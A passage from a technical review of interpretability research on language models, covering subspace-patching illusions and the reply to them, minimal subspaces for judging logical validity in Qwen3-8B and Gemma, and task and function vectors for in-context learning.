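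When the experimenters replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, the search found an even more effective direction there, so finding such a direction is not evidence that training put anything in the layer. They found the same pattern for facts in GPT2-XL, where patching along one MLP direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not after they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also showed that these patches are nearly equivalent to a common way of editing facts through a small change to an MLP's weights. This would explain why such edits work even in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

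Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it, so no signal at that position can bypass the patch. They also want evidence beyond the final output, such as which components write to the direction and which read it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as discoveries about how the network would behave under intervention. In their view, activations normally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction with a disconnected part is not suspicious.

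The reply points out that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects the direction that carries the signal in the three-unit network. That direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). A patch from 5 into 1 using this shortened vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20 percent of the full effect. The objection is sound for this network, and the test is even less informative there than the reply suggests, because the misleading diagonal keeps 40 percent of its effect under the same calculation. If both shortened vectors are scaled back to length 1, both keep their full effect, because the output depends on just one combination of the hidden units and whatever remains of any direction points the same way.

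Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2 percent of flipped answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, since their own searches often reach about 85 percent. They distrust the preference measure because it would count a fall in the correct name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 percent as removing half the preference. The starting preference in this experiment was much larger, with average odds of about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7 percent of it would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a single component that shifts the odds this far matters. The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger, because each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and never tested on others, and may only have returned the answer from the source prompt.

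Their replication agreed with the original. Interventions flipped about 70 percent of answers in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. The remaining dispute is mostly about what to call the MLP result. If a task subspace is supposed to carry what the model needs in an ordinary run, a direction that works only by activating a dormant direction does not qualify. Shi and colleagues grade it as changing the output, but not through the claimed mechanism.

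### Non-linear maps fit almost anything

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which assumes that each variable occupies a flat subspace. Causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, allows any reversible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs have different activations at every layer, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order. When each input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can handle each input separately and assign it an activation that produces the desired answer.

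The theorem doesn't imply that such a map can be learned from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, but experiments with the name task suggest that this is often possible. Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to reach 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy, on held-out prompts of the same kind, for Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Rotations came close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

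Success with a rotation is therefore much better evidence than success with a flexible map, but the choice of rotation still leaves some freedom to fit the result. When Geiger and colleagues applied their original method to random networks, accuracy stayed at chance for small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Allowing only rotations also means that the method cannot separate some features in superposition. If two features share a single number, as f₁ − f₂, swapping that number changes both.

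Philosophers face a version of this problem in deciding whether a physical system performs a computation, because under a loose enough mapping almost any system counts as performing almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes judging mappings by whether they generalize and help predict new behavior. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that even exact agreement does not determine where in the network each variable is represented.

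### Controls

Experimenters can swap a subspace, ablate it, or retain only that subspace, which is how Kean and Boix-Adsera find their minimal viable subspaces. All three methods require comparisons on prompts that were not used to find the subspace.

The effect of patching a subspace can be compared with the effect of patching its complement, which is everything outside the subspace. If patching the complement also restores the answer, the subspace is not the only part of the activation that carries the information. Patching the complement can also expose an illusion. In the two-dimensional example, the complement is the other diagonal, and patching it gives (1/2, −1/2), which moves the output just as far in the opposite direction. The two effects cancel when the whole activation is patched. If effects in GPT-2 Small added up, patching the complement of the learned MLP direction would have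 to strengthen the preference by about 55 percent.

Patching random subspaces of equal rank shows whether any subspace of that rank would have had the same effect. This test is easy to pass at low rank, because a random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 0.05 percent of the squared difference between two activations, so patching it hardly changes anything. A subspace of the same rank fitted to another task is a stricter comparison, and *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* reports both kinds. Neither tests whether the search itself could have produced the effect. To test that, experimenters can run the same search on a network with random weights, as Geiger et al., Makelov et al., and Sutter et al. did.

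Testing on unrelated tasks shows whether an ablation damages the model in general, although the k/d argument already implies that removing a small subspace will have little effect on them. Testing on closely related tasks is stricter. If performance on them drops as much as on the original task, the subspace probably holds something that all of them use.

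## A subspace for judging logical validity

Earlier work led by Hope Kean described a network in the human brain that responds to formal reasoning and is separate from the language regions. Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for a counterpart in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, using the narrow skill of judging whether a conclusion follows from two premises.

### The minimal viable subspace method

Unlike distributed alignment search, the minimal viable subspace method needs only prompts for a task. It looks for the smallest subspace that lets the model keep answering as before. For a given layer and rank k, it works as follows:

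1. Choose k orthogonal directions of length 1 and make them the columns of a matrix U.
2. Run the model on a task prompt and apply retention at every token position, so that the activation h becomes μ + UUᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the neutral mean. Let the remaining layers run normally.
3. Compare the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt with those of the unmodified model.
4. Adjust U to bring the two closer together, and repeat over many prompts.

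Step 2 reduces each activation to k numbers. With k = 2, this leaves 160 numbers for an 80-token prompt at that layer of Qwen3-8B, down from about 328,000. Later layers get all their information about the prompt from these 160 numbers.

Step 3 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of token t before and after the change. It is zero if the probabilities are the same. If the unmodified model is certain that the answer is "1" and the modified model gives "1" and "2" equal chances, the divergence is log(1/0.5), or about 0.69. The search compares the modified model's output with the unmodified model's, so it doesn't need correct answers, and it preserves the model's mistakes along with its successes.

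Kean and Boix-Adsera repeated the search for a range of ranks at 15 layers of each model. The smallest rank that works is only an upper bound, because the search can miss a smaller subspace. The search worked especially poorly on Qwen3-8B, where a single coordinate accounts for 99.98 percent of the variance from layer 6 onward, largely because of huge values at the first token. Between layers 6 and 14, the search often stalled at a divergence near 0.69, as if the subspace held no information about the answer. At layer 6, forcing the subspace to include two fixed coordinates reduced the divergence from about 0.67 to 0.003 without increasing the total rank.

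### Valid and invalid arguments

Each prompt asks the model to answer 1 if an argument is valid and 2 if it is invalid. One argument has the premises "The desk is pink" and "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", and concludes that the desk is cool. The correct answer is 2, since a desk could be pink without being cool. The same if-then premise can be used in four forms of argument.

| Form | Added premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
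|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool | The desk is pink | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool | The desk is not pink | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink | The desk is cool | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink | The desk is not cool | Yes |

Validity depends on whether the added premise concerns the "if" part or the "then" part of the rule, and on whether it affirms or denies that part. An argument is valid if the premise affirms the "if" part or denies the "then" part. Neither property predicts the answer alone, so the model has to combine them, and a weighted sum is not enough.

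The full set of 10,720 arguments covers all four forms, rules with and without a negated "then" part, 14 ways of phrasing the rule, and both English words and invented ones. Kean and Boix-Adsera fitted the subspaces to English arguments in 11 of the phrasings. They then tested the subspaces on new content in those phrasings, on the three remaining phrasings (such as "The set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts"), and on invented words, with 256 arguments in each test.

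The control tasks included recalling words from a list, answering factual questions from the MMLU benchmark, multiplying one-digit numbers, continuing a Wikipedia passage, and naming the ink color of a word that may spell a different color (the Stroop task). Some controls were too hard to be informative. Qwen scored only 54 percent on two-option pattern puzzles, for example, so a low score after an intervention would mean little.

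### Keeping and removing two dimensions

The clearest results came from a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two models.

| Test | Unmodified model | Only the subspace kept | Only the subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| New phrasings | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Invented words | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

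Guessing would score 0.50. Ablating the subspace largely preserved performance on factual knowledge, word recall, the Stroop task and multiplication, and it barely changed the predictions for the Wikipedia passages. Keeping only the subspace reduced performance on these controls to chance or below.

The control results are fairly predictable. Retention keeps only two numbers per token, which preserve very little of a factual question, so it was bound to lower MMLU accuracy. Ablation removes only two of 4,096 dimensions, so by the k/d argument it should spare most other abilities. The MMLU score is also an average over 59 question sets, three of which are about logic. If accuracy on those three fell from 80 percent to chance, the average would drop by only 1.5 percentage points.

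The results for logic itself are more informative. Retention shows that one or two numbers per token are enough for the later layers to produce the right answer. Ablation leaves almost all the other information about the premises in place, and Qwen has more than a dozen layers left to process it. Yet the model does no better than guessing, so the later layers apparently don't work out the answer again.

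### The exception: deduction in several steps

Unlike the other controls, PrOntoQA was affected by both retention and ablation. This task gives the model a list of statements about invented categories, such as "All blints are snicks" and "Hannah is a blint", and asks whether Hannah is a snick. Answering takes one to three steps. Without any intervention, Gemma scored 0.989 and Qwen 0.736, so Qwen's score could not fall much further. Qwen had scored 0.998 on an earlier version, but a model could get every answer right on that version by checking whether the category in the question appeared among the premises.

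The effect of ablation suggests that the two tasks share something. Both ask whether a statement follows from others, and some of PrOntoQA's false statements rest on the same fallacy as affirming the consequent. The effect of retention may have a separate cause. Longer deductions may require the model to return to the premises at a depth where a single inference is already finished.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested Qwen3-8B and three other models on problems that state whether A and B are true, define C in terms of them and ask for the value of C. Replacing activations with averages did the most damage in early layers for the facts, in middle layers for the definition and in late layers for the question. This order also held when the definition came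 before the facts. On two-step problems, however, the tokens for "True" and "False" in the original facts still influenced the answer in late layers, and more strongly for harder rules. Keeping only two dimensions in a middle layer would probably remove this influence.

### Verdict or answer label

The model answers with "1" or "2", so a subspace could matter only because it controls which label the model prints. Kean and Boix-Adsera checked this with two-option MMLU questions, labeling the options 1 and 2 in one version and A and B in the other. The unmodified models' scores on the two versions differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

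In the last layer tested, the rank-2 subspace in Qwen turned out to be an output channel. Ablating it reduced accuracy to zero with the labels 1 and 2 but had no effect with A and B. Guessing between 1 and 2 would have scored about 50 percent, and the scoring counted any reply other than "1" or "2" as wrong, so the model had probably stopped giving either answer. In Gemma, accuracy fell with both sets of labels, though more with 1 and 2. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest that Gemma's output channel may be more abstract.

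A similar problem can affect steering. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) examined vectors that seemed to steer a model's judgments about social norms in multiple-choice questions with answers A, B and C. The part of each vector inside the subspace that controls the choice of letter produced 93 to 104 percent of the full vector's effect, and the rest had almost no effect.

Ablating the logic subspace at layer 22 of Qwen had little effect on MMLU performance, even though the MMLU questions also used the labels 1 and 2. The subspace at that layer is therefore not a general switch between the two labels. But "1" meant "valid" for every argument, so the experiment cannot fully separate the verdict from preparation to output "1" when asked about validity. Reversing the labels in half the prompts would separate the two.

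In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this kind of change in other models. They fitted a linear readout to activations from prompts that asked whether a proposed answer was correct. They then applied the same readout to prompts where "No" meant correct, and to prompts that asked whether the answer was incorrect. They measured AUROC, the chance that the readout ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Halfway through the layers, AUROC was about 0.78 for all three kinds of prompt. Nine tenths of the way through, it was 0.81 for the original question but 0.65 and 0.63 for the other two.

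Jang and colleagues traced the drop to a small subspace, with a median rank of eight, that reflects how the model has to express its answer. They found it by comparing activations for the same input under different instructions. Removing this subspace from the readout restored most of the lost accuracy. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the removal raised the AUROC on negated questions from 0.50 to 0.83.

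The disruption appeared by three quarters of the way through the layers. The subspaces that Kean and Boix-Adsera highlight are earlier, at 61 percent of the depth in Qwen and 44 percent in Gemma. If Qwen and Gemma follow the same pattern, the validity judgment is available at those depths in a form that does not yet depend on the label.

### Verdict or reasoning

A yes-or-no verdict needs only one dimension. The subspace is trained to preserve the model's answer at the end of the prompt, so once the model has reached a verdict, the smallest subspace that works only has to hold that verdict, however much computation produced it. Kean and Boix-Adsera describe their result as evidence of "core machinery for logic", but a rank of 1 or 2 does not measure the size of that machinery.

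In earlier layers, the search generally needed higher ranks to preserve the answers, although some of these ranks may be too high because of the stalled searches. This pattern fits the idea that the subspace holds a verdict, since a model must keep the rule and the added premise until it has judged the argument and can then discard both. Probes for the two properties of the added premise and for validity also became more accurate through the middle layers and were nearly perfect by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma.

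A similar narrowing occurs when models write out their reasoning. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied models, including Qwen3-8B, that write out each step of a deduction. About 3 percent of attention heads accounted for most of each choice of premise or rule, acting just before the model named it. The heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their contributions were more spread out.

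The arrangement of the arguments in Qwen's plane is stronger evidence, because a straight line separates the valid arguments from the invalid ones. This would be impossible if one dimension recorded which part of the rule the added premise concerned and the other recorded whether it affirmed or denied that part. The four forms would then lie at the corners of a square, with the two valid forms diagonally opposite each other. The model has therefore combined the two properties by layer 22.

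The evidence from Gemma is less clear. Its rank-2 subspace shows separate clusters for the argument forms, which is more detail than a verdict requires. A rank-1 subspace was enough to preserve the answers, so the model may not need all of that detail. But the rank-1 subspace is at layer 21, and the probes reached near-perfect accuracy only at layer 24. Retaining this subspace also keeps one number at every token, and later layers could combine numbers from different tokens. Some of the reasoning may therefore happen after layer 21.

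Swapping the contents of the subspace between arguments would be a more direct test. If the subspace holds only the verdict, swapping between a modus ponens argument and a modus tollens argument should leave the answer unchanged. If it still holds the two properties of the added premise separately, swapping just one of them should change the answer from valid to invalid. Kean and Boix-Adsera propose comparing their subspaces with those found by alignment search for known logical variables, and with the J-space, a set of representations that a model can put into words.

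### Is the verdict specific to logic?

The direction for "valid" may overlap with a more general direction for "true". Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested language models on 1,280 syllogisms, half with conclusions true in the real world and half with false ones. Qwen2.5-32B recognized every valid argument with a true conclusion as valid, but only 61 percent of those with a false conclusion.

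Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity direction by subtracting the average activation for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. They computed a truth direction in the same way from single statements. Steering along the validity direction could reverse nearly all of the model's validity judgments in late layers, but almost none in early layers. The validity direction had a cosine of 0.48 to 0.64 with the truth direction, and of −0.17 to 0.13 with the directions for two unrelated yes-or-no judgments. In some late layers, steering along the truth direction also reversed many validity judgments, and steering along the validity direction reversed many truth judgments.

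If the logic subspace in Qwen3-8B contains a similar validity direction, ablating the subspace should also make the model worse at judging truth. If the cosine between the validity and truth directions is 0.5, the truth feature would lose at least a quarter of its strength. The control tasks reported as unaffected would not reveal this, because they involve choosing between two options, multiplying numbers or continuing a text. A closer control would be to test whether the model can still judge single factual statements as true or false. The test with invented words shows that the subspace supports judgments of validity when the model can't rely on plausibility, but it doesn't show that the subspace is used only for validity.

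A direction of this kind can be important even if it accounts for little of the variance in activations. In three sets of statements in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the truth direction accounted for 0.5 to 1 percent of the variance at layer 25, while the orthogonal direction with the most variance accounted for 28 to 36 percent. A search that kept only the few largest principal components could easily miss the truth direction.

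### Shared neurons and shared formats

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialization among neurons instead of directions. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had two versions with different answers. A neuron scored highly if its activation differed between the versions and the output was sensitive to that difference.

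The top 0.1 percent of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's top neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains.

Han and colleagues group logic with arithmetic and computer code, whereas Kean and Boix-Adsera could ablate the logic subspace without harming multiplication. These findings are compatible if some of the same neurons contribute to both tasks but the results are represented in different directions. The comparison is also loose, because only four of the 20 formal reasoning tasks concern logic and a model may recall the product of two one-digit numbers instead of calculating it.

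In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) tested whether a subspace can represent a reasoning concept regardless of how a text expresses it. They wrote examples of 18 concepts, such as modus ponens and the greatest common divisor, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list. They averaged the activations for each concept and took the principal components of the averages to get a ten-dimensional subspace. When they patched this subspace between two forms of the same concept, the model kept 90 to 96 percent of its ten most likely next tokens.

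That figure is hard to interpret, because patching ten random dimensions preserved about 99 percent. Ablation is better evidence that the model uses the subspace, since it changed the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.05 to 0.43. Transferring whole activations from English to mathematics left 65 to 73 percent of the top tokens the same, compared with only 16 to 22 percent from English to Python. The subspace distinguishes modus ponens from other concepts, but the texts already stated their conclusions, so the models never had to judge whether an argument was valid.

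## A subspace for the task set by examples in a prompt

The prompts about logical validity stated the task in words. A prompt can also set a task through examples alone, as in "apple → red, lime → green, corn →", which a model can continue with "yellow". The model has to infer from two pairs that it should name a color, and then apply this rule to corn. If a subspace holds the rule and not just the answer "yellow", its contents should also work for a word the model has not yet processed.

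### Task vectors and function vectors

Two groups found transferable representations of such rules in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model first compresses the examples S into a vector θ(S) and then uses this vector to process the query x:

output = f(x; θ(S)).

Attention lets every layer consult the examples and the query together, so a model need not work this way. The researchers separated the two steps as follows:

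1. Give the model the examples, followed by a dummy query such as "plum →".
2. Record the activation at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
3. In a new run, give the model only the real query, "corn →", and replace the activation at the arrow after layer L with the task vector.
4. Let the remaining layers run.

The dummy query ensures that the vector cannot contain the answer for corn, and the second run includes no examples. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy that the models had with examples in the prompt. Without the vector, they kept only 10 to 20 percent. The best layer was in the middle of the network. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the procedure as a test and counts a task vector as formed if inserting it brings accuracy close to the level with examples and above the level without them.

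Hendel and colleagues also inserted a task vector into prompts whose examples showed a different task. When the examples showed verbs changed to the past tense and the vector came from adding "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95 percent of the time. When the examples showed the last item of a list being picked and the vector came from picking the first, the model picked the first item 78 percent of the time. The later layers therefore relied mostly on the vector, even when the examples in the prompt conflicted with it.

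Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. Then, in prompts with shuffled answers, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they took the ten most influential of the model's 448 heads and summed their average outputs for a task to get the function vector. They added this vector to an activation about a third of the way through the layers, rather than replacing the activation. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples.

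| Model | No examples | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The ten heads drew most of their information from the answers in the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. This would fit how attention works, since a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions.

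Function vectors contain more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for naming capitals directly into token scores, the top tokens were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test whether raising the scores of likely answers explains the vectors' effect, they constructed new vectors that matched the originals' scores for the top 100 tokens. With the new vectors, accuracy was 4.8 percent on antonyms, compared with 48.2 percent for the original, and 58.1 percent on capitals, compared with 83.2 percent. Matching the scores of all 50,000 tokens recovered most of the effect for antonyms but only about a third for capitals.

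Some function vectors can also be combined. Given a list of countries, a model might have to copy the first, copy the last, or name the capital of the first. Adding the vectors for "copy the last" and "capital of the first", then subtracting the one for "copy the first", produced a vector for "capital of the last". GPT-J answered correctly 60 percent of the time with this vector, compared with 15 percent using the vector extracted directly from examples of that task and 32 percent using the examples themselves. The same arithmetic gave only 7 percent accuracy for antonyms. Where it works, related tasks seem to differ along a few shared directions.

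### Regression on concept coordinates

A learner could benefit from such shared directions, because it would have less to infer from each new set of examples. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked this out for linear regression. Each example is an input x, made up of d numbers, with the output y = w · x. The vector w defines the task. The assumption is that all tasks in a family satisfy

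w = Uβ,

where U is a matrix with d rows and r orthogonal columns of length 1, and r is much smaller than d. The output is then β · z, where z = Uᵀx contains the r concept coordinates of the input. The other d − r directions make no difference to the correct output.

The learner does not know U. It estimates all d entries of w from M examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. Tang and colleagues proved that its prediction splits exactly into two parts:

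prediction = z · β̂ + Δ(x).

The first part is what ridge regression would predict from the concept coordinates alone. The second, Δ(x), is leakage from the irrelevant directions.

Suppose each input has two numbers and the output is y = 2x₁, so only the first number matters. One example, (1, 1) with output 2, doesn't determine which number matters. With a tiny penalty, the learner estimates w as (1, 1), so it predicts 0 for the input (1, −1), where the correct output is 2. Regression on the first number alone would have given 2, so the leakage is −2. Adding a second example, (1, −1) with output 2, makes the two numbers uncorrelated across the examples, so the estimate becomes (2, 0) and the leakage is zero.

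Without noise, the only error in the first part comes from the penalty, which slightly shrinks the estimate of β. Since β has r entries of typical size 1, its length is about √r, and this error is at most of order √r/M. Noise in the outputs adds an error of order √(r/M). Neither expression contains d, so the leading error depends on the dimension of the subspace, r, and not on d.

The bound on the leakage is also proportional to √(r/M), but it is multiplied by factors that grow with the variation in the irrelevant directions. If each of those directions varies as much as a relevant one, the bound is of order (d − r)√(r/M), which depends heavily on d and can be far larger than the other error. A small r is therefore guaranteed to help only if the irrelevant directions vary little or the learner already knows to ignore them. The proof also requires more examples than concept dimensions, whereas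 the experiment on a language model used 12 examples and found 73 dimensions. Tang and colleagues use the theory to motivate a prediction about activations and don't claim that it proves how a transformer works.

### Patching 73 of 4,096 dimensions

Patching a small subspace should restore what a model has learned from its examples, while patching everything else should not. Tang and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama-3-8B, using 34 relations, such as country and capital, from a collection of facts. Each clean prompt gave 12 examples of one relation, followed by a query. Corrupted prompts had the same format but inconsistent examples, for instance with the answers shuffled.

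Patching the whole activation at the last token had almost no effect up to layer 14, some effect from layer 15, and a steeply rising effect after layer 21. The researchers chose layer 30 of the model's 32 layers. They paired each clean activation there with the vector the model's final step uses to score the first token of the correct answer. They then ranked orthogonal directions in activation space by how strongly each covaried with these answer vectors, and kept the fewest that accounted for 98 percent of the total, which was 73 in the main run.

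| Part patched from the clean run | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complement | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |

The model scored 66.0 percent with clean prompts. So the learned subspace restored 20.5 of the 26 percentage points lost to corruption, and the other 4,023 dimensions restored none.

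In a second test, the researchers used subjects that appear in two relations, such as a country with both a capital and an official language. They patched the subspace from a run on one relation into a run on the other. The model gave the answer for the inserted relation in 58.8 percent of cases, compared with 2.3 percent for a random subspace of the same rank, 3.3 percent for a subspace fitted to an unrelated task, and 2.5 percent with no patch. The effect therefore depends on which directions are patched, not just on the subspace's rank.

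Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results. Patching a 45-dimensional subspace at layer 27 raised accuracy from 32.5 to 53.0 percent, compared with 57.0 percent on clean prompts. Patching the complement lowered accuracy to 21.0 percent. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B had to infer from examples whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. After a 92-dimensional subspace was patched from a French run into a Spanish one, the model gave the correct French word 29.6 percent of the time, compared with 52.6 percent for the whole activation and 0.7 percent for the complement. A swap test that appears to be nearly the same intervention succeeded about 66 percent of the time with the subspace and 72 percent with the whole activation, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

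The complement sometimes has an effect too. The researchers measured how the examples changed the activation and added only part of this change to a run without examples. Adding the part inside the subspace gave 51 percent accuracy when the change came from a one-example prompt and about 66 percent when it came from a prompt with four or more. Adding the part outside gave 39 percent with one example and 58 percent with 12. Some of what the model learns from a longer prompt therefore lies outside the 73 dimensions.

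### Task or answer

The main objection is that the subspace may represent the answer, such as "Paris", instead of the rule "name the capital". The researchers fitted the subspace to the output vectors of correct answers, in an activation just before the last layers. By then the model has probably computed most of its answer.

The patching results don't rule this out, because the clean and corrupted runs had the same query. If the clean run has already produced "Paris", copying that answer into the corrupted run restores the correct output, whether or not the rule is copied too. The swaps have the same weakness, because the run that supplied the new contents was about the same country and had already produced the answer that counted as a success. A subspace fitted to an unrelated task would fail whether the original subspace holds the rule or the answer, since it would cover the wrong kind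 of answer.

Tang and colleagues present other evidence that the subspace represents the task. They computed the change that examples make to an activation and measured how well these changes grouped by relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.41 inside the subspace and 0.11 in the full space. Grouping by prompt format, such as question-and-answer or plain prose, scored −0.01 inside the subspace and 0.13 in the full space. But the same pattern would appear if the subspace represented the answers instead of the task, because capitals resemble other capitals more than they resemble languages, and the capital of France is the same in any format.

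The rank also suggests that the subspace holds more than the identity of the task. Thirty-four relations have 34 average activations, which span at most 34 dimensions. The estimated rank was 73 in the main run, and it was still 61 or 62 when more data removed some of the noise. The additional dimensions could hold differences between answers within a relation, or a model might represent one relation in several ways.

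Results from earlier layers support the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues fitted a new subspace at each layer and repeated the swaps. In the middle of the network, swapping whole activations began to redirect the answers at an earlier layer than swapping the subspaces did. They suggest that the model already has the task information at those layers but has not yet compressed it. Another explanation is that the middle layers hold the task in directions that a search based on answer vectors misses.

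*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) provides evidence that such directions exist. It compares function vectors with the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to an earlier activation to see which token it would predict. When the task was to give a word's first letter, a function vector made one Llama model answer correctly with a score of 0.96, but the logit lens recovered the answer with a score of 0.05. For capitals in another Llama model, the scores were 0.88 and 0.06. A vector can therefore make a model perform a task without containing the answer in a form that the final step can decode.

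A dummy query would help test whether the 73-dimensional subspace carries the task or the answer. Suppose its contents are copied from a prompt that ends with France into a run that ends with Japan. The model should answer "Tokyo" if the contents carry the task and "Paris" if they carry the answer. A failure to answer "Tokyo" at layer 30 would be hard to interpret, because the model has few layers left in which to look up a new capital, so the test would also have to cover middle layers. The existing results show that a small late subspace carries most of what the model has worked out from the examples and the query together. The evidence that a representation of the task alone can transfer comes from task vectors, whose rank these experiments did not measure.

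### The concept behind a description

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a subspace without using the answers. They gave models examples such as "small, buzzing insect ⇒ bee", then asked for the word that fit a new description. Llama-3.1 70B was right 75 percent of the time after one example and 88 percent after 24.

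The researchers recorded activations at the last token for many descriptions and searched for coordinates that stayed in close agreement from the middle to the late layers. Before searching, they subtracted the average over all the descriptions. This removed most of what the prompts had in common, including the task of naming the thing described, and left the differences between concepts, such as a bee and a clock. The subspace is therefore better suited to representing the inferred concept than the task.

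Patching the subspace at a middle layer restored most of the probability that the model lost when the researchers corrupted the prompt. The best recovery, on a logarithmic scale, was 91 percent for corrupted descriptions in the examples, 88 percent for corrupted words in the examples and 98 percent for a corrupted query. Recovery from both kinds of corrupted examples peaked near layer 40 of 80 and then declined, while recovery from a corrupted query was still 82 percent at layer 78. Patching random subspaces of the same rank had much less effect.

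The attention heads fit this order. When the examples were corrupted, the heads that mattered were mostly in layers 17 to 40, with earlier heads using the examples and later ones using the query. So the examples seem to shape the representation in the first half of the network, well before the depth at which Tang and colleagues fitted their subspace.

Retaining only the subspace preserved nearly all of the model's performance except in the final layers. Ablating it lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, reducing the word's probability to less than about 37 percent of its original value. The model did not fail completely, and ablation did less damage when the prompt contained more examples. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has partly redundant routes to the answer.

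They also tested whether relations between concepts persist when the examples change. They measured the shift from one concept to another under one set of examples, then rotated it to fit the subspace under a second set, using a rotation learned from other concepts. Adding the rotated shift moved the model toward the new word almost as effectively as a shift measured under the second set. The concepts are therefore arranged similarly in the two contexts, although the orientation of the arrangement in activation space differs. The effect was weaker in smaller models.

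### Task vectors as sums of latents

A task vector can also be broken down into the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, did this mainly in Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer model. They averaged the activations at the arrow tokens after layer 12 to get a vector for each task. Passing this vector through an autoencoder gave more than ten active latents on average, most of them irrelevant, and the reconstruction steered the model less well than the original vector. The autoencoder was not trained on averaged activations.

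They therefore adjusted the latents' strengths directly, starting from the autoencoder's reconstruction. They added the reconstruction to the activations in prompts without examples, measured the loss on the correct answers, and changed the strengths to lower this loss plus a penalty on the strengths' total size. This removed 70 percent of the active latents in Gemma 1 2B, and 50 to 80 percent across several models, while keeping the task vector's effect.

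The procedure selects latents that steer well, so their success at steering is not independent evidence that the model uses them. Their behavior on ordinary text is better evidence, because the search did not optimize for it. One latent for antonyms is active on the word "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. On prompts with examples, 90 percent of the total activation of such latents, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution latents, falls on the arrows, where the model is about to answer. Steering with most of them improved only one task, but tasks that involved translating into English shared a latent, and a separate one had to specify the language.

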